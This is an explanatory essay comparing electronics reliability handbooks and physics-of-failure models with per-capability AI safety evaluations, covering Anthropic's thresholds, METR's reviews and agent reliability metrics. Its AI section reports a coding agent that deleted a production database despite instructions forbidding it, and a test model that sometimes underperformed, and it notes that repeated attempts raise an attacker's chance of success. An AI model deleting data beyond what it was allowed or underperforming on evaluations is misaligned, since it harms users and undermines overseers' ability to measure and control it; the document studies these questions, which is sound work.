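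I find Economou's argument mostly convincing. A constant failure rate can give the right number of failures over a product's life even if it gets their timing wrong. The assumption matters a lot for warranties, spares and deciding when to retire equipment. But the wrong shape of curve seems unlikely, by itself, to make a prediction 39 or 218 times too high.

### Failures that don't come from parts

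Most failures may not come from parts at all, which is a bigger problem for the optimistic predictions. Peter and colleagues give the results of two surveys of failures in electronic systems, one published by Denson in 1998 and the other by Pecht and Nash in 1994.

| Cause of failure | Denson | Pecht and Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | 22% | 16% |
| Design | 9% | 21% |
| Manufacturing | 15% | 18% |
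| External causes | 12% | not given |
| Other, such as software and management | 22% | 17% |
| Total of the printed figures | 80% | 72% |

The columns don't add up to 100%, and Peter and colleagues don't explain the gap. Part of it may be equipment returned with no detectable defect, which other researchers treat as a separate category. If we leave out the missing share, parts account for 28% of the failures in the first survey and 22% in the second.

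These percentages limit how accurate a parts handbook could be. If parts cause 22% of failures, even a perfect forecast of part failures would overstate the system's MTBF by a factor of about 4.5. At 16%, the factor is about 6. The true gap may be smaller, because the handbooks took their rates from field records that probably counted some failures with other causes as part failures. Still, the gap could explain much of the error in the military predictions, though not a factor of 218.

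Electronics Cooling describes a batch of radio amplifiers at Westinghouse in which repeated heating and cooling made a wire rub against the package around it until the insulation wore through and the amplifier shorted. A table of part failure rates would not have predicted this, because the problem was how the wire and the package fitted together.

The problem grew as parts got better, because the sum of the part failure rates covered a shrinking share of the failures. Peter and colleagues cite a review in which parts caused about half the failures in certain aircraft electronics in 1971. By 1990, the share was almost negligible in aircraft systems that had been in service for two to eight years.

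Bellinger and colleagues had already warned in 1968 that the predictions left out design faults and changes in maintenance, both of which contributed to field failures. For some equipment, they wrote, these causes could account for most failures during certain periods.

### What the defenders said

Morris, a supporter of the handbook quoted by Peter and colleagues, conceded in 1990 that it "is not intended to predict field reliability" and generally doesn't predict it well in absolute terms. In this view, much of the criticism concerned a use that the handbook was never meant for. *Use and Application of MIL-HDBK-217*, a paper that went online in 2006, similarly sets out to correct misconceptions about the handbook's purpose and limits. This is a reasonable reply to complaints about absolute errors, but a weaker one to the SINCGARS results, because comparing rival bids was one of the handbook's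 purposes.

Denson, whose survey attributed 22% of failures to parts, had worked on new handbook models in the late 1980s. So people who worked on the handbook knew about the causes of failure it left out. They added these causes to the calculation using the process grades that ended up in 217Plus.

The most practical defence of handbook predictions is that a company can correct them using its own experience. Economou describes a telecommunications product with a predicted failure rate of 5%, a target of 1% and a measured rate of about 2% over two years. Since the prediction was 2.5 times the measured rate, the company could divide the handbook prediction for its next product by 2.5. Economou reports that this technique had been 80% to 100% accurate, but does not list the cases. The example leaves out returns with no defect, customer mistakes and the occasional bad batch, and Economou altered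 the figures to protect the companies' data.

The correction should work if the next product comes from the same designers and factory and goes to similar customers. But much of the corrected prediction's accuracy then comes from the field data, and the handbook is used only to estimate how much difference the new parts list makes.

Some critics of the handbooks have a stake in a rival method. Peter, Das and Pecht work at the University of Maryland's Center for Advanced Life Cycle Engineering (CALCE), which develops methods and software for the physics-of-failure approach. Das also co-wrote the Army survey, and another CALCE researcher co-wrote the SINCGARS article. Economou suspected that the critics were promoting their own interests and also had a point, and I think that is about right. But TRW and Tandem had no obvious stake in physics of failure, and they also found large errors. Even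 in Economou's own example, a prediction was off by a factor of 2.5.

### Why engineers kept using the handbook

In February 1996 an assistant secretary of the Army issued a policy against the handbook. General Motors announced that it would comply and told its engineers not to use the handbook or similar methods. An Army regulation from 2011 still barred the handbook from requests for bids, on the grounds that it was unreliable and could lead to misleading predictions. But these rules covered only one military service and one car company, and many other buyers went on asking for handbook predictions.

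In a 2008 survey by the Navy center that was planning a revision of the handbook, 80% of respondents said they still used it. Peter and colleagues give no sample size, and people who answer a survey from the handbook's maintainers may be unusually attached to it. But Pandian and colleagues confirm that the aviation industry was still using it a decade later. Software companies that had built the handbook into their products listed Boeing, Airbus and Lockheed Martin among their customers.

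Jais and colleagues blame the handbook's continued use on familiarity, convenience, and contracts that failed to rule it out. Timing also matters because a project manager who needs a prediction for a bid next month can't wait for field data.

The guidelines that Kosinski and colleagues wrote for the Aerospace Corporation, dated October 2024 and posted online in July 2025, are a good source on recent practice in the space industry. Two of the four authors work for Raytheon and Lockheed Martin and have to produce handbook predictions themselves. They write that it is well known throughout the industry that the handbook "produces incorrect failure rates". They also say that no handbook will ever accurately predict true reliability.

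Even so, they don't recommend abandoning the handbook. They consider it good for resistors and capacitors built to military specifications, and a viable option for many other parts if engineers add modern corrections. They strongly encourage using operating or test data instead for integrated circuits, and describe the handbook's models for transformers, fuses and quartz crystals as antiquated. One popular set of corrections estimates how much parts have improved since the handbook's data was collected, but those estimates stop at 2010.

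Kosinski and colleagues leave the argument about constant failure rates to academic groups such as CALCE. They say wear-out has historically not been a problem for electronic parts in space, even on 15-year missions, though newer parts might not last as long.

Data from parts already in orbit, their preferred source, also has problems. Many parts have never failed in orbit, and a record of zero failures isn't enough to determine a failure rate precisely. When a unit does fail, the data may not show which circuit card or component caused the failure.

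## What does mechanism-based analysis do differently, and where does it fall short?

Mechanism-based analysis, which electronics engineers call physics of failure, starts from the ways a product can break. Engineers work out what conditions the product will face, where those conditions could damage it, and how long the damage will take to cause a failure. The approach is about as old as the military handbook. According to Peter and colleagues, the Air Force's Rome laboratory and a research institute sponsored the first symposium on it in 1962.

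### The procedure

Peter and colleagues describe five steps, which an engineer could apply to a circuit board for a car as follows.

1. Identify where and how the board could fail. The site might be a solder joint under a chip, the failure mode an open circuit, and the mechanism fatigue, in which repeated heating and cooling slowly cracks the solder.
2. Choose a model for each mechanism. This is an equation that relates time to failure to stresses, materials and dimensions.
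3. Measure the inputs and how much they vary. No two joints have exactly the same height, and no two drivers use their cars in the same way.
4. Compute the time to failure as a distribution, which gives the share of boards that will have failed by each date.
5. Compare the result with the requirement, such as no more than 1% of boards failing in ten years. If the board misses the target, change the design and repeat.

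Mechanism-based analysis shows a designer which joint is likely to crack first and why. In principle, it also covers problems between parts, such as the wire at Westinghouse that rubbed against its package, if somebody thinks to look there. Electronics Cooling points out that civil engineers have long worked this way out of necessity. They usually build only one copy of a bridge, so they can't wait to measure a failure rate.

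### Lifetimes under heat

Many failure mechanisms speed up with heat because they involve chemical reactions or atoms moving through a material. For these, engineers use the Arrhenius relation to compare a hot test with normal use:

$$AF=\exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right]$$

*AF* is the acceleration factor, the number of hours of use that one hour of testing represents. *E*<sub>a</sub> is the activation energy, the minimum energy the process needs, *k* is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10<sup>−5</sup> electronvolts per kelvin), and the temperatures are in kelvin. Lindsey (2024), in *NASA Methodology for Physics of Failure-Based Reliability Assessments Handbook*, gives an example with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts (eV), a test at 125°C and use at 55°C:

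$$AF=\exp\left[\frac{0.7}{8.617\times10^{-5}}\left(\frac{1}{328}-\frac{1}{398}\right)\right]\approx 78$$

A test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, therefore represents about 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years. This is the basis of accelerated testing. Lindsey describes the usual life test for semiconductors as 1,000 hours at 125 to 150°C on a sample of 77 parts. If all 77 survive, the tester can be 90% confident that fewer than about 3% of such parts would fail in the same test. That bound is useful, but a board with hundreds of parts needs a much lower one.

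The 0.7 eV is only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. Pandian and colleagues collect published activation energies for the slow breakdown of the thin insulating layer inside a transistor. One source gives a range of 0.3 to 1.0 eV, and another gives 2 eV. The 1,000-hour test represents nine months at 55°C if the activation energy is 0.3 eV, and 57 years if it is 1.0 eV.

The calculation also assumes that the same failure mechanism dominates in the test and in use. If the test is hot enough to melt solder or soften a plastic, parts will fail in ways that customers would never see. Lindsey includes a warning from NASA's electronic parts group against choosing a higher temperature just to finish a test on schedule.

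Even a well-chosen test may not show how the failure rate changes with age. According to the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis, engineers typically count failures only at the end of a test. They then can't tell whether the parts failed early or late, so they assume a constant failure rate, as the handbooks do.

### Lifetimes under temperature swings

A solder joint connects materials that expand by different amounts as they warm up. Every swing in temperature strains the joint, and after enough swings it cracks. A simplified form of the Coffin–Manson relation, named after two materials researchers of the 1950s, compares swings in a test with swings in use:

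$$AF=\left(\frac{\Delta T_{\text{test}}}{\Delta T_{\text{use}}}\right)^m$$

Suppose the temperature swings by 100 degrees in the test and by 40 in the field, and the exponent *m* is 2. The acceleration factor is (100/40)<sup>2</sup> = 6.25, so if joints typically crack after 1,000 cycles in the test, they should last about 6,250 cycles in the field. A board that warms up and cools down once a day would reach that number in about 17 years, and one that does so ten times a day would reach it in about 1.7 years.

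Both boards could have the same average temperature. A formula that takes one steady temperature, like the military handbook's for transistors, would then give them the same temperature factor.

These constants are also illustrative. Lindsey gives exponents of 1 to 3 for fatigue in ductile metals, which include solder, and 6 to 8 for brittle materials such as ceramics. With one cycle a day, an exponent of 1 would shorten the predicted life from 17 years to about 7, and an exponent of 3 would lengthen it to about 43.

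The simple relation also ignores how fast the cycles are and how hot they get. A later version by Norris and Landzberg adds both:

$$AF=\left(\frac{\Delta T_{\text{test}}}{\Delta T_{\text{use}}}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{f_{\text{use}}}{f_{\text{test}}}\right)^{\beta}\exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right]$$

Here *f* is the number of cycles per day and *T* is the highest temperature in the cycle. Lindsey quotes values for lead-free solder of α = 1.9, β = 0.33 and *E*<sub>a</sub>/*k* = 1,414. If the test runs 24 cycles a day between 25 and 125°C, and the board in use cycles once a day between 20 and 60°C, the factor is about 4.0 and the predicted life is 11 years instead of 17. With ten cycles a day in use, the factor is 8.5 and the predicted life is 2.3 years. Each slow cycle does more damage because the solder has more time to deform,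 so ten times as many cycles shorten the life by a factor of less than five. Both models predict that the board that cycles ten times a day will fail much sooner, but they differ on the number of years.

### From one lifetime to a distribution

Real products go through a mixture of stresses. The usual way to add them up is the Palmgren–Miner rule, which treats each cycle as using up a fixed fraction of the joint's life:

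$$\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i}=1 \quad\text{at failure}$$

Here *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of cycles of type *i* so far, and *N*<sub>i</sub> is the number that would cause failure if the joint went through nothing else. If the board with one 40-degree swing a day also goes through one 100-degree swing a month, it uses up 365/6,250 + 12/1,000, or about 7%, of its life each year, so it should last about 14 years.

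Lifetime also varies between customers. With the original constants and one swing a day, a board whose temperature swings by 30 degrees would last about 30 years, and one whose temperature swings by 50 degrees would last about 11. Engineers often handle this variation with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values for the inputs thousands of times and calculates a lifetime for each draw. *Cumulative degradation methodology to predict reliability of electronic systems* (Thiel, Griggio and Tiku, 2021) describes a method of this kind from Microsoft for consumer electronics and other hardware with complicated patterns of use.

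Sometimes an engineer can combine the distributions directly. Radiation gradually damages transistors in orbit, but the dose on a given mission is uncertain, and some transistors tolerate more than others. Let *H*(*x*) be the probability that the mission's dose stays below *x*, and let *g*(*x*) describe how the doses at which transistors fail are spread. Lindsey gives the probability of failure as

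$$P_{\text{fail}}=\int [1-H(x)]\,g(x)\,dx$$

The probability is close to zero if nearly all the transistors tolerate far more than the mission is likely to expose them to, and it rises as the two distributions overlap more. In Lindsey's example, *g* comes from tests on ten transistors. That is enough to estimate a typical tolerance, but the estimate for the weakest transistor in a thousand depends on the shape of the curve the engineer fits to those ten points.

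### Combining the mechanisms

A board may have dozens of mechanisms at work, and whichever finishes first ends its life. Statisticians call these competing risks. If the mechanisms are independent, the board survives to time *t* with probability

$$R(t)=R_1(t)\times R_2(t)\times\cdots\times R_n(t)$$

where *R*<sub>j</sub>(*t*) is the probability that mechanism *j* has not yet caused a failure. This is the handbooks' series system again, with mechanisms in place of parts. The main improvement is that each mechanism can have a failure rate that rises or falls with time.

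Mechanism-based analysis also relies on combining results for separate mechanisms into one for the whole board. Electronics Cooling suggests calculating the time to failure for each mechanism and using the shortest as the board's. This works if one mechanism is much faster than the others. But if ten independent mechanisms each have a 10% chance of causing a failure within ten years, the board's chance of failing in that time is 65%. If the same badly made boards are vulnerable to all ten, the figure could be as low as 10%. We can't tell which figure is right from models of the separate mechanisms.

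Lindsey devotes a chapter to this problem. In one example, a component designed for use on Earth has a 20% chance of failing during a space mission from its ordinary causes and a 70% chance of failing from radiation. Assuming independence, the total is

$$0.2+0.7-(0.2\times0.7)=0.76$$

The last term avoids double-counting components that would fail from both causes. The total would be 0.70 if every component with an ordinary weakness also failed from radiation, and 0.90 if no component had both problems.

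Lindsey tells analysts to check for such dependence, but the chapter's own example of related failures leaves it out. The example combines a 20% chance of failure in normal use with a 12% chance of failure from a manufacturing nonconformity. It multiplies the two to get a 2.4% overlap, which is correct only if they are independent, and so arrives at a total of 29.6%. Without that assumption, the total could be anywhere from 20% to 32%.

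Dependence between components can also make a backup ineffective. Lindsey notes that accumulated radiation damages a spare semiconductor device even while it is switched off. A second copy therefore doesn't protect against this mechanism, though a backup with a different design might.

### Does FIDES count?

The French handbook FIDES is described as mechanism-based, but this is disputed. The FIDES group says its guide takes into account "all technological and physical factors that play an identified role". In the comparison that Peter and colleagues reproduced in 2015, FIDES is also credited with identifying failure mechanisms.

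Six years later, two of those three critics supervised a thesis that rejected the claim. In the thesis, *Assessment of FIDES Reliability Prediction Methodology*, Gaonkar (2021) argues that FIDES uses formulas from physics without doing the analysis they require. It assigns one activation energy to a whole family of components, although different failure mechanisms in the same component have different activation energies. It has no inputs for the materials and dimensions inside a part, such as the thickness of the layer that holds a chip in place. It ignores the order in which stresses occur and produces a constant failure rate. Its audit of the company's processes, which includes questions such as whether management reviews deal with reliability, can also change the prediction by a factor of eight.

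Gaonkar also compared FIDES predictions with laboratory tests. For a tantalum capacitor, FIDES gave a mean time to failure of 1.3 million hours, or 148 years, but in the test 63% of the capacitors failed within about 760 hours. The gaps for two types of LED were at least as large.

The capacitor test doesn't show that FIDES is wrong by a factor of 1,000 in ordinary use. The test ran at 85°C and 85% humidity, with 7.9 volts on a part rated for 6.3. FIDES excludes wear-out and failures from known overstress, so a test designed to wear parts out quickly under too high a voltage is largely outside its scope. However, the capacitor formula omits humidity, which is a real weakness because people use electronics in damp places.

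Gaonkar is right that FIDES isn't physics of failure as the five-step procedure defines it. But FIDES is closer to physics of failure than the military handbook is, because it has separate terms for stresses such as temperature cycling and vibration, and it lets engineers describe the conditions in each phase of use. *Assessment of the FIDES Guide 2022 Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Reliability Prediction* (Gaonkar, Patil and colleagues, 2023) examines the same question for the next edition.

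### What the analysis can miss

Mechanism-based predictions leave out failures from any mechanism that nobody thought of. Handbook rates at least come from field records, which include failures that nobody understood. The omission matters most for new technology. Bechtold, Kilgore and colleagues (2016), in *Integrated Reliability*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, warn that rapidly changing electronics keep introducing new failure mechanisms. Chips with smaller features can also wear out sooner, and aircraft makers increasingly use commercial chips.

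Engineers also need to know the conditions the product will face. Peter and colleagues, who favor the approach, attribute most of its weaknesses to missing information about use and to the randomness of the damage itself. Designers can forecast a satellite's temperature swings fairly well, but they have to guess at a laptop's, because one customer leaves it on a desk and another carries it through the snow every morning.

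Other information exists but belongs to manufacturers. In the 1980s, researchers developed models for the military handbook that required data on how many defects a chip factory produced. Manufacturers considered those figures commercially sensitive, and the handbook never included the models. Peter and colleagues say that physics-of-failure models stayed out of the handbook for similar reasons. A buyer who can count the chips on a board may still have to ask the manufacturer what is inside them.

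Stresses can interact, too. Gaonkar cites research by Perkins and Sitaraman that found temperature cycling followed by vibration did more harm than the same stresses in the opposite order. The cycling deformed the solder, and cracks then started more quickly. The Palmgren–Miner rule gives the same answer in either order. An engineer can test the two together, but five stresses can be applied in 120 different orders, and the duration of each can also vary.

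Mechanism-based analysis takes time and money. Gaonkar acknowledges that defenders of the handbooks object to the cost and that some investment is necessary. Supporters reply that finding a design fault early saves more than the analysis costs. That may be true for an aircraft maker, but it is less plausible for someone who needs a quick, rough estimate for a cheap product.

### How well do the predictions hold up?

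There is much less evidence that mechanism-based predictions match lifetimes in the field than that handbook predictions fail to match them. The case for mechanism-based analysis rests mainly on its reasoning and laboratory tests.

The tests do show that electronic parts can wear out. Gaonkar lists 22 studies of electronic parts and assemblies, from solder joints to power modules, in which the failure rate rose with time. But many of these were stress tests, and a test meant to wear parts out will usually find wear-out. This may be why the results seem to conflict with the experience of Kosinski and colleagues, who reported that wear-out had historically not been a problem for electronic parts in space.

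Pandian and colleagues describe one test of a prediction on a larger piece of equipment. A project funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Navy's air command examined an H-60 helicopter gear in which engineers had planted a crack. Adding measurements from the running system to the physical model improved the estimate of the gear's condition. The result is encouraging, but the test involved a mechanical part with a known defect, and the engineers could update their model as the crack grew. A designer predicting the life of a new circuit board has none of these advantages.

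Pandian and colleagues also reproduce an assessment of prediction methods against eleven questions from the engineering standard IEEE 1413. The approach based on stress and damage models gets "yes" on ten and "can be" on the other, far better than any handbook. The questions cover whether a method identifies mechanisms, states its assumptions and accounts for materials, among other things, but not whether its predictions have been accurate.

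Bechtold and colleagues, working on a project of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, a research cooperative, found that companies, universities and government bodies had no consistent way to verify, calibrate and validate reliability models. The cooperative then started one project to develop physics-of-failure models for semiconductors and another partly to examine how well those models held up in service. The plan was sensible, but it shows that, half a century after the first symposium, people in the industry thought the validation still needed to be done.

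SAE International has since published a recommended practice for the method, *Reliability Physics Analysis of Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Equipment, Modules and Components* (2021), intended mainly for aerospace, automotive, defense and similar uses. It will probably make analyses more consistent, but the long use of the military handbook suggests that this won't necessarily make them more accurate.

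The physical approach is therefore most convincing when an engineer uses it to find a weak point or choose between two designs. In the solder example, every version of the model predicted that ten swings a day would be much worse than one, but a claim that the board will last 17 years needs better evidence.

### Checking the product in service

Monitoring can replace some guesses about use with measurements. Pandian and colleagues describe three ways to do it. Designers can add a "canary", a small element that fails before the rest of the product to give warning. They can track a measurement that drifts before a failure, such as the resistance of a connection. Or they can record temperatures and vibration and feed them into the damage models.

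For example, the designers of the board with a life of 6,250 cycles might have expected one cycle a day. After five years, they would assume it had used 29% of its life. If a recorder shows two cycles a day, the figure is 58%, and the owner can plan to replace the board years earlier. Peter and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring as a supplement, although they stress that it assesses a product's current condition and doesn't predict reliability.

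A recorder that feeds a solder model won't detect corrosion. Engineers can also compare a unit with healthy ones, and any unusual behavior may reveal a mechanism they hadn't considered. But they can't tell from an unusual reading how long the unit has left, and sensors add cost and weight. Monitoring also can't help a buyer choose between designs that nobody has built yet.

### Software

Software doesn't wear out. It fails when it receives an input or encounters a situation that its programmers handled wrongly, and under the same circumstances it will fail the same way on the first day or in the tenth year. The IEEE standard excludes both software and human reliability.

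The omission matters for complete systems, because even a perfect analysis of the solder, chips and wires would leave software failures unexplained.

Engineers can still look for the causes of failures in software, including AI models, but the equations don't carry over, because software has no activation energy that would let them convert six weeks of testing into nine years of use. Testers can run a program faster than its users do, but the extra runs are informative only if they include the situations that the users will meet.

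## What do per-capability evaluations of AI measure, and when do their totals mislead?

Per-capability evaluations measure what an AI model can do in one domain at a time, such as biology or hacking. The component here is a single ability of the model. Developers compare the results with thresholds, add safeguards if the model reaches one, and then decide whether to release a whole product.

### From domain tests to a release decision

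Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, regularly publishes a risk report covering all its models, as it committed to do in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It also publishes a system card with each release, which explains how the new model changes the latest risk report's conclusions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers one trained network released as two products. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The two products have the same capabilities but different risks, because risk also depends on who can use a capability and what the safeguards block.

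The card covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, harmful requests and agent behavior. The thresholds for catastrophic harm concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

A model that refuses to help with a weapons test will get a low score even if it knows the answers. Anthropic therefore ran many of the biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version without safeguards to measure the model's full ability. The human testers generally had extended thinking, web search and research tools switched on. Even the helpful-only version sometimes refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

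For chemical and biological weapons there are two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. The automated tests for CB-1 gave these results:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Level that Anthropic considers notable |
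|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10 pathogens |

Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1. It therefore uses classifiers that screen conversations in real time, controls on who is exempt from them, rewards for reporting ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. With these in place, it judges the catastrophic risk to be low but not negligible.

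The CB-2 decision relied more on judgment. Biology experts gave the model's help a median score of 2 out of 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means its insights are comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2 because it had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and tended to make mistakes that only experts would catch. As a precaution, Anthropic still restricted access to some advanced biology capabilities.

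In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the same decision about the next model, released in November, but asks what result would have changed it. In two exercises with that model, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But graders had never rated any report's feasibility above 3 out of 10. Mowshowitz says of the process, "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." The complaint is fair for CB-2, because an outsider can't tell how Anthropic would weigh a higher score on one test against a low score on another.

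Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs). According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon marks two of these levels, for automating and for accelerating machine-learning research, as "CCL not reached". FutureSearch considers the company well short of the levels at which it would raise an alert. A reader who saw only the two entries couldn't tell whether the model was just below the levels or far below them.

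Developers also ask outsiders for assessments. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, assessed the research abilities of Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Its conclusion agreed with Anthropic's, but the two weren't independent, because an error in the company's scores could have made both wrong.

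Evidence other than capability scores can also change a risk estimate. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

### A threshold at a factor of two

Anthropic has a separate threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

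In the public version of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

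The public report therefore sounded more certain than the private one that the factor was below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which was meant as an early warning.

On the same day, METR published a broader study based on eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying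 it could help other developers go faster. As a result, outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning.

Anthropic then gave two different answers within two days. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole.

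Mowshowitz objected to the system card's conclusion, and Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thought the company had already crossed the threshold. The disagreement is partly about what to assess. If the danger comes from a company's whole research effort speeding up, testing each model separately can miss it even if every score is accurate.

### The handbook and the evaluation compared

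Capability evaluations have several weaknesses in common with the reliability handbooks.

| Electronics handbook | AI evaluation | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Base failure rate, from records of similar parts | Benchmark score, from a fixed set of tasks | The sample may not resemble future use |
| Environment factor, such as 24 for a missile launch | Test setup, including tools, instructions, time and safeguards | A result from one setting may be badly wrong in another |
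| Data on obsolete parts | Worn-out benchmarks, which models have nearly mastered or seen in training | The numbers are least useful for the newest technology |
| Sum of the parts' failure rates | Composite index of many benchmark scores | One number hides where the weakness is |
| Minimum MTBF in a contract | Capability threshold in a safety policy | The result may depend on how people choose or word the target |

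The handbook accounts for changes of environment better than AI evaluations do. An engineer who moves a transistor from a controlled room to a missile can look up a multiplier, though it may be wrong. AI evaluators have no standard table for converting a score from one set of tools to another, so they have to run the test again.

Old data can also overstate or understate risk. The military handbook's outdated formulas made new memory chips look much less reliable than they were. A saturated benchmark, one that no longer registers improvements, can make a dangerous capability look as if it has stopped growing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations of research ability have saturated.

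An electronics buyer set the required MTBF and a contractor tried to meet it, whereas an AI developer usually writes its own threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the results. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant people, but now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give such people significant uplift, but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, since the old wording could cover a model that merely saves an expert some time. But readers can't take a finding that a model is below the new threshold as evidence that it would have been below the old one.

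### Why a capability score isn't a failure rate

A capability score measures how well a model does on a task when somebody tries to help it succeed, whereas a failure rate measures how often something goes wrong in use. Completing 60% of a set of hacking tasks doesn't mean a model will cause harm 60% of the time, and it might never cause any if nobody with bad intentions can use it. A much weaker model could still do serious damage if its operators let it delete important files.

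Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured capability and reliability separately for 15 models on two benchmarks. For reliability, they tested whether agents behaved consistently, handled small changes, predicted when they were likely to fail and avoided harmful actions. They found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it.

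They also show why an average success rate isn't enough to describe an agent. Suppose that an agent has a probability *p*<sub>t</sub> of completing task *t*. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of its outcomes over *T* tasks as

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

An agent with an average success rate of 50% has a consistency of 1 if it always completes the same half of the tasks and never completes the rest, but a consistency of 0 if it has a 50% chance of completing each task.

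The difference matters if an attacker can try again, because the erratic agent will probably complete any task within a few tries, while the consistent agent will never complete the half it fails. Even a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A capability evaluation for a weapons threshold should therefore estimate the best result a determined user could get. A reliability test for an ordinary product should measure both the system's usual behavior and its rare, serious failures.

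### Averages that hide a weakness

Suppose a developer tests whether two models refuse harmful requests in ten domains. Model A refuses 97% of the requests in every domain. Model B refuses every request in nine domains, but only 75% of those about biological weapons. B has the higher average, 97.5%.

If each model receives 10,000 harmful requests in every domain, A answers 3,000 in total, including 300 about biological weapons, and B answers 2,500, all about biological weapons. B therefore looks safer on average, even though it answers more than eight times as many requests as A in what may be the most dangerous domain.

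Giving the biology score more weight would help, but somebody then has to decide how many answers about shoplifting are as bad as one about a pathogen. Rabanser and colleagues face a similar problem with the safety of agents. They define a safety score as

$$R_{\text{saf}}=1-P(\text{violation})\times E[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

In Rabanser and colleagues' safety score, a low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. So does an agent that commits a high-severity violation, such as destroying a customer's records, in 1% of tasks. Few customers would consider the two equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters, and they treat any decline in the safety measures as a separate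 constraint.

### Composite indices

A composite index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. The usual method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, then fits a curve such as

$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

*C*<sub>m</sub> is the ability of model *m*, *D*<sub>b</sub> is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *a*<sub>b</sub> determines how sharply the score rises with ability. Unlike a plain average, this formula doesn't automatically make a model tested only on hard benchmarks look worse than one tested on easy ones.

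The formula also shows how benchmarks become less informative as models improve. If *a*<sub>b</sub> is 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of ability raises the score to 73%. For a model already three units above the difficulty, one more unit raises the score only from 95% to 98%, which can be hard to distinguish from noise or mistakes in the answer key.

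A handbook's sum at least follows from stated assumptions about how equipment fails, but nothing similar connects a composite index with the probability of harm. The index can rise because a model has improved at mathematics, even if its ability in biology hasn't changed. Two models with the same index can also have very different weaknesses.

Anthropic tracks its progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite from the research group Epoch AI. METR's main analysis of this index gave an acceleration of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

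The estimate also depends on which models are included. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when recent unreleased models were added. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

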